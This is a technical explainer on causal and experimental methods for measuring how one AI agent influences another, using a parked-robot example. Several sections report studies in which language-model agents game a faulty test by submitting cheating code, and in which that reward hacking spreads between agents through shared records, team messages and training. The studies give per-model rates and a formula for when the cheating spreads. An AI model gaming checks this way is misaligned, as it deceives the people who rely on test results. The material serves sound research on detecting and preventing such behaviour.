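*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example in which one side threatens to retaliate if attacked. The threat may be real or a bluff, and the adversary decides whether to attack without knowing which. If the threat is real and the adversary attacks, both sides lose 1,000. Otherwise, neither gains or loses more than 1. The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the threat is real and the adversary holds back, and in the other, it is a bluff and the adversary attacks. Two robots, A and B, that meet head-on in a narrow aisle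 can face the same kind of game. One has to give way, but the rewards don't determine which, so whether A displaces B depends on which equilibrium training reaches.

Hammond and colleagues deal with this by asking whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or only in some. For each variable, they add a second node representing the rule that sets it, which is the agent's policy for a decision and a set of probabilities for a chance variable. Arrows between the rule nodes show which policies depend on which other rules, and they can form loops because each agent's best policy depends on the other's. A designer could then ask whether banning A from parking reduces damage in every equilibrium. The designer can claim that the ban is safe only if it does, and one bad equilibrium is enough to justify a warning. The answer also depends on assumptions about how the agents choose their policies, and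 Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the game's probabilities and rewards.

The effect of a change also depends on which agents know about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents know about, such as a new speed limit for A that B's developer never hears about. The paper also covers commitment, in which an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins.

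The path test can miss influence that an agent gains by committing to a policy. Suppose B has to choose its route before it can see the aisle. A's parking can't affect B's route on that run, so the diagram has no path and the test finds no incentive. But if A parks every day, B may learn to avoid the aisle, and A then gets the higher reward. *Discovering Agents* analyses a game of this type, in which one agent's action affects only the other agent's utility, but its policy can still affect its own utility because the other agent adapts to it. For agents that keep learning together, the designer therefore needs a diagram that includes their policies as well as a single run.

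### Finding out which parts are agents

The path test also assumes that the designer knows which nodes are decisions. This may be unclear in a system with many trained components. For example, B's route planner could be a fixed table or something that adapts to its results.

*Discovering Agents* proposes settling the question by experiment, since an agent, by definition, adapts to the consequences of its actions. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way with probability 0.25. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will change direction. A rock that happens to be in a useful place would not move. The procedure has four steps:

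1. List the variables and, for each one, the rule that sets it.
2. Change one rule while holding all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining rule adapts. If it does, draw an arrow between the two rules.
3. To tell goals from means, repeat the test after cutting a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects in the model, yet the mouse still adapts to where it is, so getting the cheese is a goal.
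4. Check that the adaptation stops when the suspected decision no longer affects anything.

A variable whose rule adapts in this way is a decision, and the variables it adapts to for their own sake are utilities. To test B's route planner, an engineer could make the ramp more dangerous, retrain B and see whether it takes the ramp less often. The retraining is essential because a frozen policy can't adapt, so it generally doesn't count as an agent under this definition, although the policy and its training process together do.

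The paper proves that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, some of which are demanding. Every agent has to choose optimally in every situation, including those the experiment creates, and the experimenter has to be able to make any variable respond to its causes in any way. Training often doesn't produce optimal choices, so if B keeps taking a ramp that has become dangerous, B may not be an agent, or it may have learned badly.

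The choice of variables also affects the result. If the chosen variables omit an agent's true utility but include its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. When several agents share one utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

### When a group acts as one agent

Sometimes several components should be treated as one agent, because testing them separately misses an incentive. Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the prediction for the action it takes. Neither has a path to its own utility through the state of the world, so the single-agent test finds no incentive to influence that state. Yet the system as a whole acts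 to change the state in ways that raise the reward.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. Roughly, a one-agent model is valid if each intervention on the detailed model, translated into the simple model's terms, leads to the same outcomes in both. They prove that a one-step actor-critic system meets this condition and that the combined agent maximises the reward itself. The one-agent diagram has a path from the action, through the state, to the reward, so the test now finds the incentive. Designers should therefore apply the path test to groups that might act together as well as to each member.

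Groups also vary in how closely they resemble a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and used a model with one agent per country to predict the new pollution levels. Their baseline prediction was that nothing would change.

| Voting method | Change in prediction error compared with the baseline |
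|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting the best choice | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

Countries using either of the first two methods behaved much like single agents. With the third method, the one-agent model was misleading, at least in this simplified simulation.

Agents that share a goal don't necessarily act as one agent. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Merging all agents with the same utility, as the procedure in *Discovering Agents* does, can therefore give wrong predictions.

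Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in any meaningful sense if its members' policies never respond to changes in anything else. Among other uses, they suggest that such a result could eventually help show that language models assigned to argue against each other are not secretly cooperating. But so far the framework describes agents that have settled into an equilibrium, and they have not yet tested it on teams of language models.

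### Removing the reward for influence

Once a designer has found a dangerous path, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest training the agent so that effects along it no longer count. They divide the state of the world into an ordinary part and a delicate part, Z, which is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to write a good reward. A person's political views are an example. The agent then chooses its action a to maximise

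U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had under a default action ā. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves in other ways, but none for what it achieves by changing Z.

In the first version of the parked robot, let Z be B's route and let the default be not parking. A's score for parking is now 5.4, because the calculation assumes that B behaves as if A hadn't parked. A's score for not parking is 6.4, so A doesn't park and B's route is unaffected.

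Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path goes the long way round. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

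The influence can remain after the incentive for it is removed. In the second version of the parked robot example, parking saves A loading time whatever B does, so A still parks when the credit for B's route is removed, and the damage rate stays at 0.22.

A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows the same limitation. A system recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Training with a path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and it didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

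The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They note that similar earlier proposals, including rewards based on a fixed model of the user, rely on this assumption implicitly. One harmful example can show that a system is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open problem. B's route is unstable because ordinary parking is enough to send B up the ramp.

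The designer also has to estimate Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues recommend simulating what would happen under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how Z normally changes or hold Z at its current value. Any of these methods removes the incentive, even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. Over several time steps, however, experiments on the real system can't always establish the correct value, because the formula may treat the same earlier event as having happened in one part of the calculation but not in another. For example, it may include a blocked aisle that slows A but that B never encounters. Calculating this case requires a simulator that can combine the two histories, since they can't both happen in a real warehouse.

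### Wrong and incomplete diagrams

Two systems can have the same diagram but different incentives. The redesigned recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks, passes the path test, but *Discovering Agents* points out that it may still have an incentive to change users' opinions, depending on where the predictions come from. If the model learned from the clicks of users whose opinions earlier recommendations had already changed, its predictions include the extra clicks that come from changing opinions. The system can then earn more reward by changing opinions, although no path in the diagram shows this. Everitt and colleagues recognised this risk and suggested training the model on posts offered one at a time. According to *Discovering Agents*, the path test is reliable only if the rule behind each chance or utility node is independent of all the other rules. A designer can partly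 check this by asking what data produced each component.

When in doubt, it is safer to include an arrow, because a missing arrow can hide a real incentive, while an extra one can only add paths and so at worst raises a false alarm. But over many time steps almost everything in a shared warehouse affects almost everything else, and a diagram that includes all these effects will flag nearly every variable.

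The reward formula is a poor guide to which arrows to leave out. Farquhar and colleagues warn that leaving the delicate part of the world out of the formula doesn't remove the incentive if that part interacts with something the formula does include. For example, even if A's reward counts only A's own deliveries, there is a path through B if B's route affects congestion and congestion affects A's next delivery. In that case, the second version of the parked robot example becomes the same as the first.

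Designers know some of the graph's arrows for certain because they chose the reward and what each agent observes. To find the rest, they need experiments or a graph inferred from logs. If another company built B, they may not know its reward. Every game model requires the players' utilities, and Vonk and colleagues describe working these out as a demanding task.

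## Testing by experiment whether one agent changes another

A developer who knows neither B's policy nor its reward can still make A act one way on some runs and another way on the rest, and watch what B does. This directly tests how intervening on A's action affects B, and it requires far fewer assumptions than a causal diagram.

### The basic experiment

For the parked robot, the procedure has five steps:

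1. Choose the action to vary and its alternative. Here, A parks or drives on.
2. Decide what to measure before seeing any results. B's route shows whether A influences B, and the damage rate shows whether A's parking endangers B.
3. On each run, let a random draw decide whether A parks, whatever A's own policy would have chosen.
4. Hold fixed whatever can be fixed, such as the starting positions, B's orders and both agents' policies.
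5. Compare B's behaviour on the runs with parking and the runs without.

A spilled pallet may still send B up the ramp, but it can't affect the random draw, so spills occur about equally often in both groups and don't bias the comparison. With language-model agents, the experimenter can vary a message instead of a movement.

The control group should differ from the treatment group only in the factor being tested. This matters because agents built on the same model often behave alike without any contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. In a writing exercise, agents in separate runs gave their first story the same title.

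A control group can also show that an apparent influence has another source. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a model private briefings on a budget and let them discuss it for 30 rounds. The copies answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers drifted about 0.92 points more than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing privately also drifted about 0.7 points more than the no-discussion copies. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent social effect therefore arose without interaction, and the remainder was small enough to be due to chance.

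The message also has to reach the other agent before that agent decides what to do. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports that in a pilot for a study of cheating, none of 36 agents from three models had read a teammate's message. The notice about it reached them only after they had decided to submit their work. If the researchers had not checked whether the agents read the message, the experiment would have seemed to show that those agents resist influence.

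### The influence score

The difference between B's two ramp rates, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, is one measure of influence. When B has many possible actions, a single number for the whole change in its policy is more convenient. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) provided one in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although they used it to reward agents during training for influencing each other. At that time, researchers were training small neural networks from scratch in simple games, and the networks often failed to learn to cooperate.

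The score compares B's policy given what A did with B's average policy over everything A might have done:

influence = Σ_b p(b | a, s) × ln[ p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ]

Here a is A's action, b ranges over B's possible actions, and s is everything else B responds to, including its memory of earlier steps. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if B ignores A. Its average over A's actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

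Suppose A parks on half of runs. B's average chance of taking the ramp is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the score is

A parks: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.55) ≈ 0.258

A doesn't park: 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.45) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.55) ≈ 0.293

The average is about 0.28 nats. With two equally likely actions, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which would mean that A's action fully determined B's.

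The score measures how much A changes B's behaviour, not whether B is better or worse off, because the calculation doesn't use the damage rates. If the ramp had a damage rate of 0.01 instead of 0.25, parking would lower the damage to B from 0.046 to 0.028, and the score would still be 0.28.

The average score also depends on how often A acts. If A parked on only 1% of runs, the score would fall to about 0.013 nats, although parking would affect B as much as before. An auditor who compares two designs should therefore make A park equally often in both. Averages can also hide brief episodes of influence. In the games that Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent's influence through messages exceeded its mean on fewer than 10% of time steps.

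Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that one agent may influence another uncooperatively. They thought messages were safer than actions, because a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. This protects at most the listener, since a message that teaches an agent to cheat on a test can raise that agent's reward and harm whoever relies on the test.

The calculation requires B's probabilities, which Jaques and colleagues took from B's network or from a second network trained to predict B. An auditor without access to either network has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

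### How many runs an experiment needs

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the effect. The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment detects a real effect of the stated size four times out of five, and raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. To compare two rates p₁ and p₀, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

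Detecting a difference between damage rates of 0.22 and 0.07 takes about 83 runs per group. Detecting one between 0.08 and 0.07 takes about 10,900, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. That many runs are possible in a simulator but probably not in a real warehouse.

Changes in behaviour are often much easier to detect than the harm they cause. Ten runs per group are enough to distinguish rates of ramp use of 0.8 and 0.1. An auditor with little time could first establish that A displaces B, then use other data to estimate how dangerous the ramp is. This works only if the ramp is as dangerous for a displaced robot as for one that chose it freely.

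A small experiment that finds no effect does not rule one out. If B suffered damage in 7% of runs in each group of 83 runs, the data would still be compatible with parking raising the damage rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid applied this method in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design, sample size and analysis before each experiment began. No correct code could pass the faulty test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code anyway or stop and report the fault.

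Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. A label usually marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and as rejected otherwise. In most experiments, Vaid planted a record, changed one feature of it, and gave each version to fresh agents, typically 84 per condition.

The cheating rates of 94% after an accepted cheat and 4% after honest work seem to come from an earlier experiment, in which live teammates filled the record. Nobody assigned those agents to see a cheat, and a problem that tempts one agent may also tempt its teammates. The planted records give stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

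Luna's starting rate of 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar gap to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. For Luna, the teammate's cheat therefore probably accounts for about 52 points of the rise from 7% to 96%, and the instructions for the rest. An auditor who used only lone agents as the control group would attribute the whole rise to the teammate.

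Other planted changes show what encourages copying and what prevents it:

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
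| The cheater's endorsement in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 63% |

Agents' odds of copying the same cheat were about 22 times higher when the record marked it as accepted than when the label was missing, negative or later reversed. This suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. Permission can't be the whole explanation, though, because most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. The record also contained working code that they could copy for a test that no honest solution could pass.

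Replacing the automatic label with an AI reviewer did not stop the copying either. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat. It is unclear how much of that 34% the exposure caused, because the right baseline could be anywhere from 7% to 44%, depending on how the instructions are worded.

Warnings worked best before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, one warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2.

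The effect also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Clearing the conversation history therefore removed most of the influence.

To study how cheating spreads over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

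Within the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is partly observational, because Vaid decided where the planted cheater sat and whether the honest agents gave warnings, but the agents' own behaviour then determined who had a cheating neighbour. Anything that tempted an agent's neighbours could also have tempted the agent. If the two percentages pool both problems, the difference between the problems would widen the gap even without copying. Seeing teammates fail may also lead agents to cheat, even when no teammate cheats. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. Comparing the planted cheater's six neighbours with agents elsewhere, in the first round only, would be a cleaner test.

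An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one type of task, so the results don't show how easily other kinds of rule-breaking spread.

### Experiments with different results

Ozer and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a similar task. They put three agents of the same model in a team with a scripted fourth, and told the agents that they had already failed three times. The scripted teammate either announced that it had cheated and that everyone does, or announced that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. Across 420 teams, 66.2% of agents cheated after the first message, 55.7% after the second and 62.9% after silence. The averages conceal large differences between models:

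| Model | Read the message | Cheated after a cheating teammate's message | Cheated after silence | Cheated after an honest teammate's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 98% | 78% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85% | 90% | 78% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 77% | 83% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
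| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A teammate's bad example can't increase cheating in a model that always cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the teammate's message, and 86% of its agents had written the wrong answer into their code before the message was sent. DeepSeek usually tried an honest solution first, and the messages could make it cheat much more or much less. The two Claude models read about the cheating, did not copy it, and disclosed the teammate's behavior in most of their final reports.

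The results of the two studies conflict less than they appear to from the averages alone. In Vaid's experiments, agents saw working code, often with an official label, whereas Ozer's agents read one short message from a teammate. It also made no difference when Vaid's cheater only endorsed the cheat in the chat, and in both studies an honest message had more effect than a dishonest one. Ozer and colleagues also looked for contagion among the unscripted agents and found no clear sign of it, but only 60 of 1,260 agents posted anything, so there was little to copy.

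The ranking of models by how often they cheat changes with the setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then showed code those models had written for other tasks to 14 models that had not been trained this way. After seeing ten examples from the more contagious of two such small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, the later Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and could revise its code after seeing the test results, it cheated in about 25% of those cases, which a test limited to first attempts would have missed.

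Hu and colleagues also had the cheating models write plans for other agents to carry out. Plans from the more contagious source led to cheating in every model they tested, while plans from a model without the special training led to almost none. This control shows that the content of the plans caused the cheating, rather than merely having a planner.

Their paper also gives a condition for when cheating spreads along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let θ₁ be the chance that it passes by cheating when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ the chance that it passes when none are. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share by about

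R = k × θ₁ / u₀

With illustrative values of five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, cheating dies out if honest attempts pass 80% of the time (R ≈ 0.63) and grows if they pass 30% of the time (R ≈ 1.67). Hard tasks are therefore more dangerous, because fewer honest successes dilute the cheats. The formula assumes that agents see random samples of earlier work and that their habits stay constant along the chain. In practice, the cheating code sometimes acquired more persuasive justifications as it passed from agent to agent.

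Agents can also influence each other in tasks that don't involve cheating. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had pairs of open models classify texts, then showed one model the other's opposing answer and explanation. They repeated each step ten times to estimate how much the probability of each answer changed. The shifts were usually large, and depended more on which model received the opposing answer than on which model gave it. Answering consistently did not make a model resistant to influence, since one model gave the same answer to 99.95% of the sarcasm questions in repeated trials, yet was the easiest to sway. In roughly 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the model shown an opposing answer became more confident in its original one. Part of the shift may come simply from being asked to reconsider, which could be tested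 with a control group asked to reconsider without seeing an opposing answer.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) kept an environmental rule fixed and added one piece of information at a time to a purchasing agent's instructions. Telling the agent whether another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit was enough to cause large compliance failures across the 12 models they tested.

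Exposure to more sources does not always influence agents more. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that a feed made agents' wording converge, but that spreading the same amount of exposure over several sources gave no reliable advantage. In Vaid's planted records, three cheats increased cheating more than one did, but three cheats were also more code to read. The evidence that warnings help is consistent, however. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that agents pass on by persuading each other, and found that the ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about them.

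### When the control group feels the treatment

The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that treating one unit doesn't change another unit's outcome. Interference breaks this assumption, and agents that share an environment interfere with each other almost by definition.

It can even reverse the result. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new policy that makes robots park in aisles is safe. Its robots work in pairs, one pair to a warehouse, and a robot's damage rate is 0.22 if its partner parks and 0.07 if it doesn't. The company could assign the policy in three ways:

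- Give it to one robot in each pair. The robots with the policy have partners that don't park, so their damage rate is 0.07, while the others suffer 0.22. The policy seems to reduce damage by 0.15.
- Toss a coin for each robot. Half of the robots in either group have a partner that parks, so both groups average 0.145 and the policy seems to do nothing.
- Toss a coin for each warehouse. Damage is 0.22 where both robots have the policy and 0.07 where neither does. Only this design shows what would happen if every robot had it.

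The remedy is therefore to randomise whole groups. If the agents form one large network, the experimenter first has to divide it. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) proposes splitting the network into clusters of closely connected members and assigning everyone in a cluster to the same condition. Randomising individuals rarely produces the conditions the experimenter wants to compare. If each agent has six neighbours and a coin flip decides whether each neighbour is treated, all six are treated in only one case in 64.

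Some units in a real network are still connected to units in other clusters. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) establishes conditions under which assigning neighbours to treatment or control together reduces the bias from interference, and reports large reductions in simulations. Removing the bias completely requires the stronger assumption that units in different clusters don't affect each other. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) calls this partial interference and proposes a design that estimates the effect on treated units separately from the spillover to others. The problem is easier with software agents, because an experimenter can run many copies of the whole group with no contact between them.

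The drawback is that each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Zheng and colleagues estimated that treating their eight interacting agents as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. If robots in groups of eight resembled each other to the same degree, detecting the damage from parking would take about 159 robots per arm, or 20 separate warehouses, instead of 83 independent observations. Ozer and colleagues allowed for this grouping by resampling whole teams when they computed their margins of error. In Vaid's networks, the comparison of 30% with 12% covers 764 agents on each side, but they come from only four networks per side, each with 191 unplanted agents.

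### Influence on what another agent learns

In all these experiments on language models, the influenced agents had fixed weights, so the same policy produced different actions because it received different information. This also explains the carry-over to new problems, since the earlier cheat was still in the agent's conversation. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports another case of drift, in which agents showed more antisocial traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made the drift worse.

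An agent can also change the policy that another agent learns, and an experiment on a fixed policy can miss most of that effect. Suppose B trains for months beside A, which often parks, and learns to take the ramp 60% of the time even when the aisle is empty. B's damage rate in A's absence is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. If B still takes the ramp 80% of the time when A parks, an experiment on the trained B finds that parking raises damage by 0.05, from 0.17 to 0.22. But if B had never met A, its damage rate would have been 0.07, so the experiment misses a larger increase of 0.10, which remains when A does nothing or is absent.

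The experimenter has to repeat the training to detect this. Some copies of B train with A and others without it, each from a different random starting point. The experimenter then freezes all the copies and tests them in identical situations. Removing A also removes its traffic and its competition for charging bays, so to isolate the effect of parking, the copies in the second group should train with a version of A that never parks.

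Each training run now counts as one observation, so these experiments take a lot of compute. An exact permutation test calculates how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, however clear the result. Adding a fourth run to each group lowers that minimum to 0.03.

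Jaques and colleagues compared agents trained with the influence bonus to agents that could see each other's actions but received no bonus, using five training runs for each version. The groups trained with the bonus eventually earned significantly more in both games. In one game, the influencing agent learned to move only when going after an apple, and others learned to read its movements as a sign of apples they couldn't see. Some agents influence learning by design. Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier method, LOLA, that trains an agent to take into account how its policy will affect the other agents' learning.

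Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would permanently change later models. An experiment could test this by training several copies of a model on a team's accepted work and several others on the same work with the cheats removed, then giving each copy new problems to solve alone.

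## Separating direct harm from harm that travels through other agents

An experiment that makes A park on some runs and not on others measures the total effect of parking, including the effect of B's response. Relying on that total can lead engineers to fix the wrong component. If B's planner sends it up a dangerous ramp whenever something is in the aisle, parking will look dangerous even though the fault is mostly in the planner. In the sepsis example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, if a different suggestion would have helped only because the clinician would have overridden it, retraining the AI to make that suggestion would teach it to recommend treatments that clinicians reject.

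The total effect can also be zero when parking has sizeable effects that cancel out. Suppose the ramp had a damage rate of about 0.036 instead of 0.25. Parking would still double the risk in the aisle, but it would also send B up the ramp, which would be safer than the aisle. B's damage rate would be about 0.049 whether or not A parked.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports a cancellation of this kind between language models that pass each other internal representations instead of text. On a set of maths problems, communication lowered one model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point overall. Receiving any message, even one produced for a different problem, lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, while problem-specific content raised it by 5.17.

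### Two routes from parking to damage

To separate the routes, let A do one thing while B responds as if A had done another. In a simulator, an engineer could do this by feeding B a false signal about the aisle. This gives four damage rates:

| | B responds as if A is not parked | B responds as if A is parked |
|---|---|---|
| A is not parked | 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21 |
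| A is parked | 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.115 | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22 |

From a baseline of 0.07, changing only B's response adds 0.14 (the natural indirect effect), and changing only A's position adds 0.045 (the natural direct effect). *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) takes these definitions from Pearl.

The two effects sum to 0.185, more than the total effect of 0.15, because a parked robot narrows the aisle, which endangers B only if B is in it. The direct effect of 0.045 assumes that B stays in the aisle 90% of the time, but once B responds to the parked robot, it is there only 20% of the time.

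The parts do add up if we measure one of them in reverse. Start from 0.22, with A parked and B responding to it, and take A away without letting B's response change. The rate falls to 0.21, so the reverse direct effect is −0.01, and

0.15 = 0.14 − (−0.01)

We could equally well reverse the part due to B's response. Stopping that response while A stays parked lowers the rate from 0.22 to 0.115, a change of −0.105, and the total is again 0.045 − (−0.105) = 0.15. B's response therefore accounts for 93% of the total by the first calculation and 70% by this one. Both percentages are correct, so an audit should report all four rates. The rates also help in choosing a repair. Widening the aisle until a parked robot adds no danger would cut the damage rate when A parks from 0.22 to just 0.21, whereas retraining B to ignore parked robots would cut it to 0.115.

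### Agent-specific effects

When agents act many times, B's response is no longer a single choice. B's detour may change where A goes next, which changes what B sees after that. Triantafyllou and colleagues define the agent-specific effect for this setting by means of three imagined worlds with the same noise:

1. The acting agent takes the action under study, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
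2. The acting agent takes the reference action, and everyone again responds naturally.
3. The acting agent takes the reference action, the chosen agents repeat their later actions from world 1, and all other agents repeat theirs from world 2.

The agent-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in world 3 minus its probability in world 2. In the robot example, the aisle is empty in world 3, but B chooses its route as if A were parked. The B-specific effect of parking is therefore 0.21 − 0.07 = 0.14.

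An older tool, the path-specific effect, measures the effect of a change that travels along some arrows of the causal graph and is blocked along the rest. Triantafyllou and colleagues show why it fails in the medical example once there are two rounds of treatment. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, and we want to measure the part of treatment E's effect that travels through the clinician. An analyst might let the clinician see E, let the patient's condition develop as if the AI had suggested C, and hold the AI's next suggestion at its recorded value.

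If the clinician instead ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is critical, seeing E changes nothing in the first round. The patient's condition therefore stays the same, as does everything later, so the calculated effect is always zero. The calculation excludes the possibility that actually receiving E would have changed the patient's condition in the second round and led the clinician to take over.

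Letting E affect the patient's condition restores the response but creates the opposite error. Even if the clinician never overrides the AI, E can help the patient directly, and the calculation attributes that improvement to the clinician.

The agent-specific effect avoids both errors. World 1 lets E take full effect to show what the clinician would do, and world 3 transfers only the clinician's actions to a patient for whom the AI suggested C. A clinician who never overrides acts the same way in both worlds, so the effect is zero. Path-specific effects can't express this because they compare only two worlds.

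### Estimating the effect after a failure

The definition also has a counterfactual version for a single recorded run. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Infer the noise: draw values for all the noise terms that are consistent with the record.
2. Change the action: rerun the model with the alternative action and the same noise, and note what the chosen agents do.
3. Replay the responses: rerun it with the original action restored. The chosen agents take the actions noted in step 2, and all others take their recorded actions.
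4. Average: repeat with fresh draws, 100 times in their experiments, and compare how often the outcome occurs with what happened on the recorded run.

Take the crash in which A parked, B took the ramp and B suffered damage. If a single number v governs damage on both routes, B would have escaped with probability 0.70 had A not parked. To find how much of this travels through B's response, keep A parked but let B choose as if the aisle were empty. B still takes the ramp with probability 0.125, and the damage happens again. Otherwise B drives past the parked robot, where damage requires v below 0.10. Since v was below 0.25, this has probability 0.4. The chance of damage is

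0.125 + 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.475

So B's response alone would have saved it with probability 0.525. The other 0.175 of the 0.70 comes from the aisle being safer without A.

If the ramp and the aisle have independent damage numbers, about 0.79 of the total of 0.83 travels through B, a share of 95% compared with 75% in the other version.

### What the data leave open

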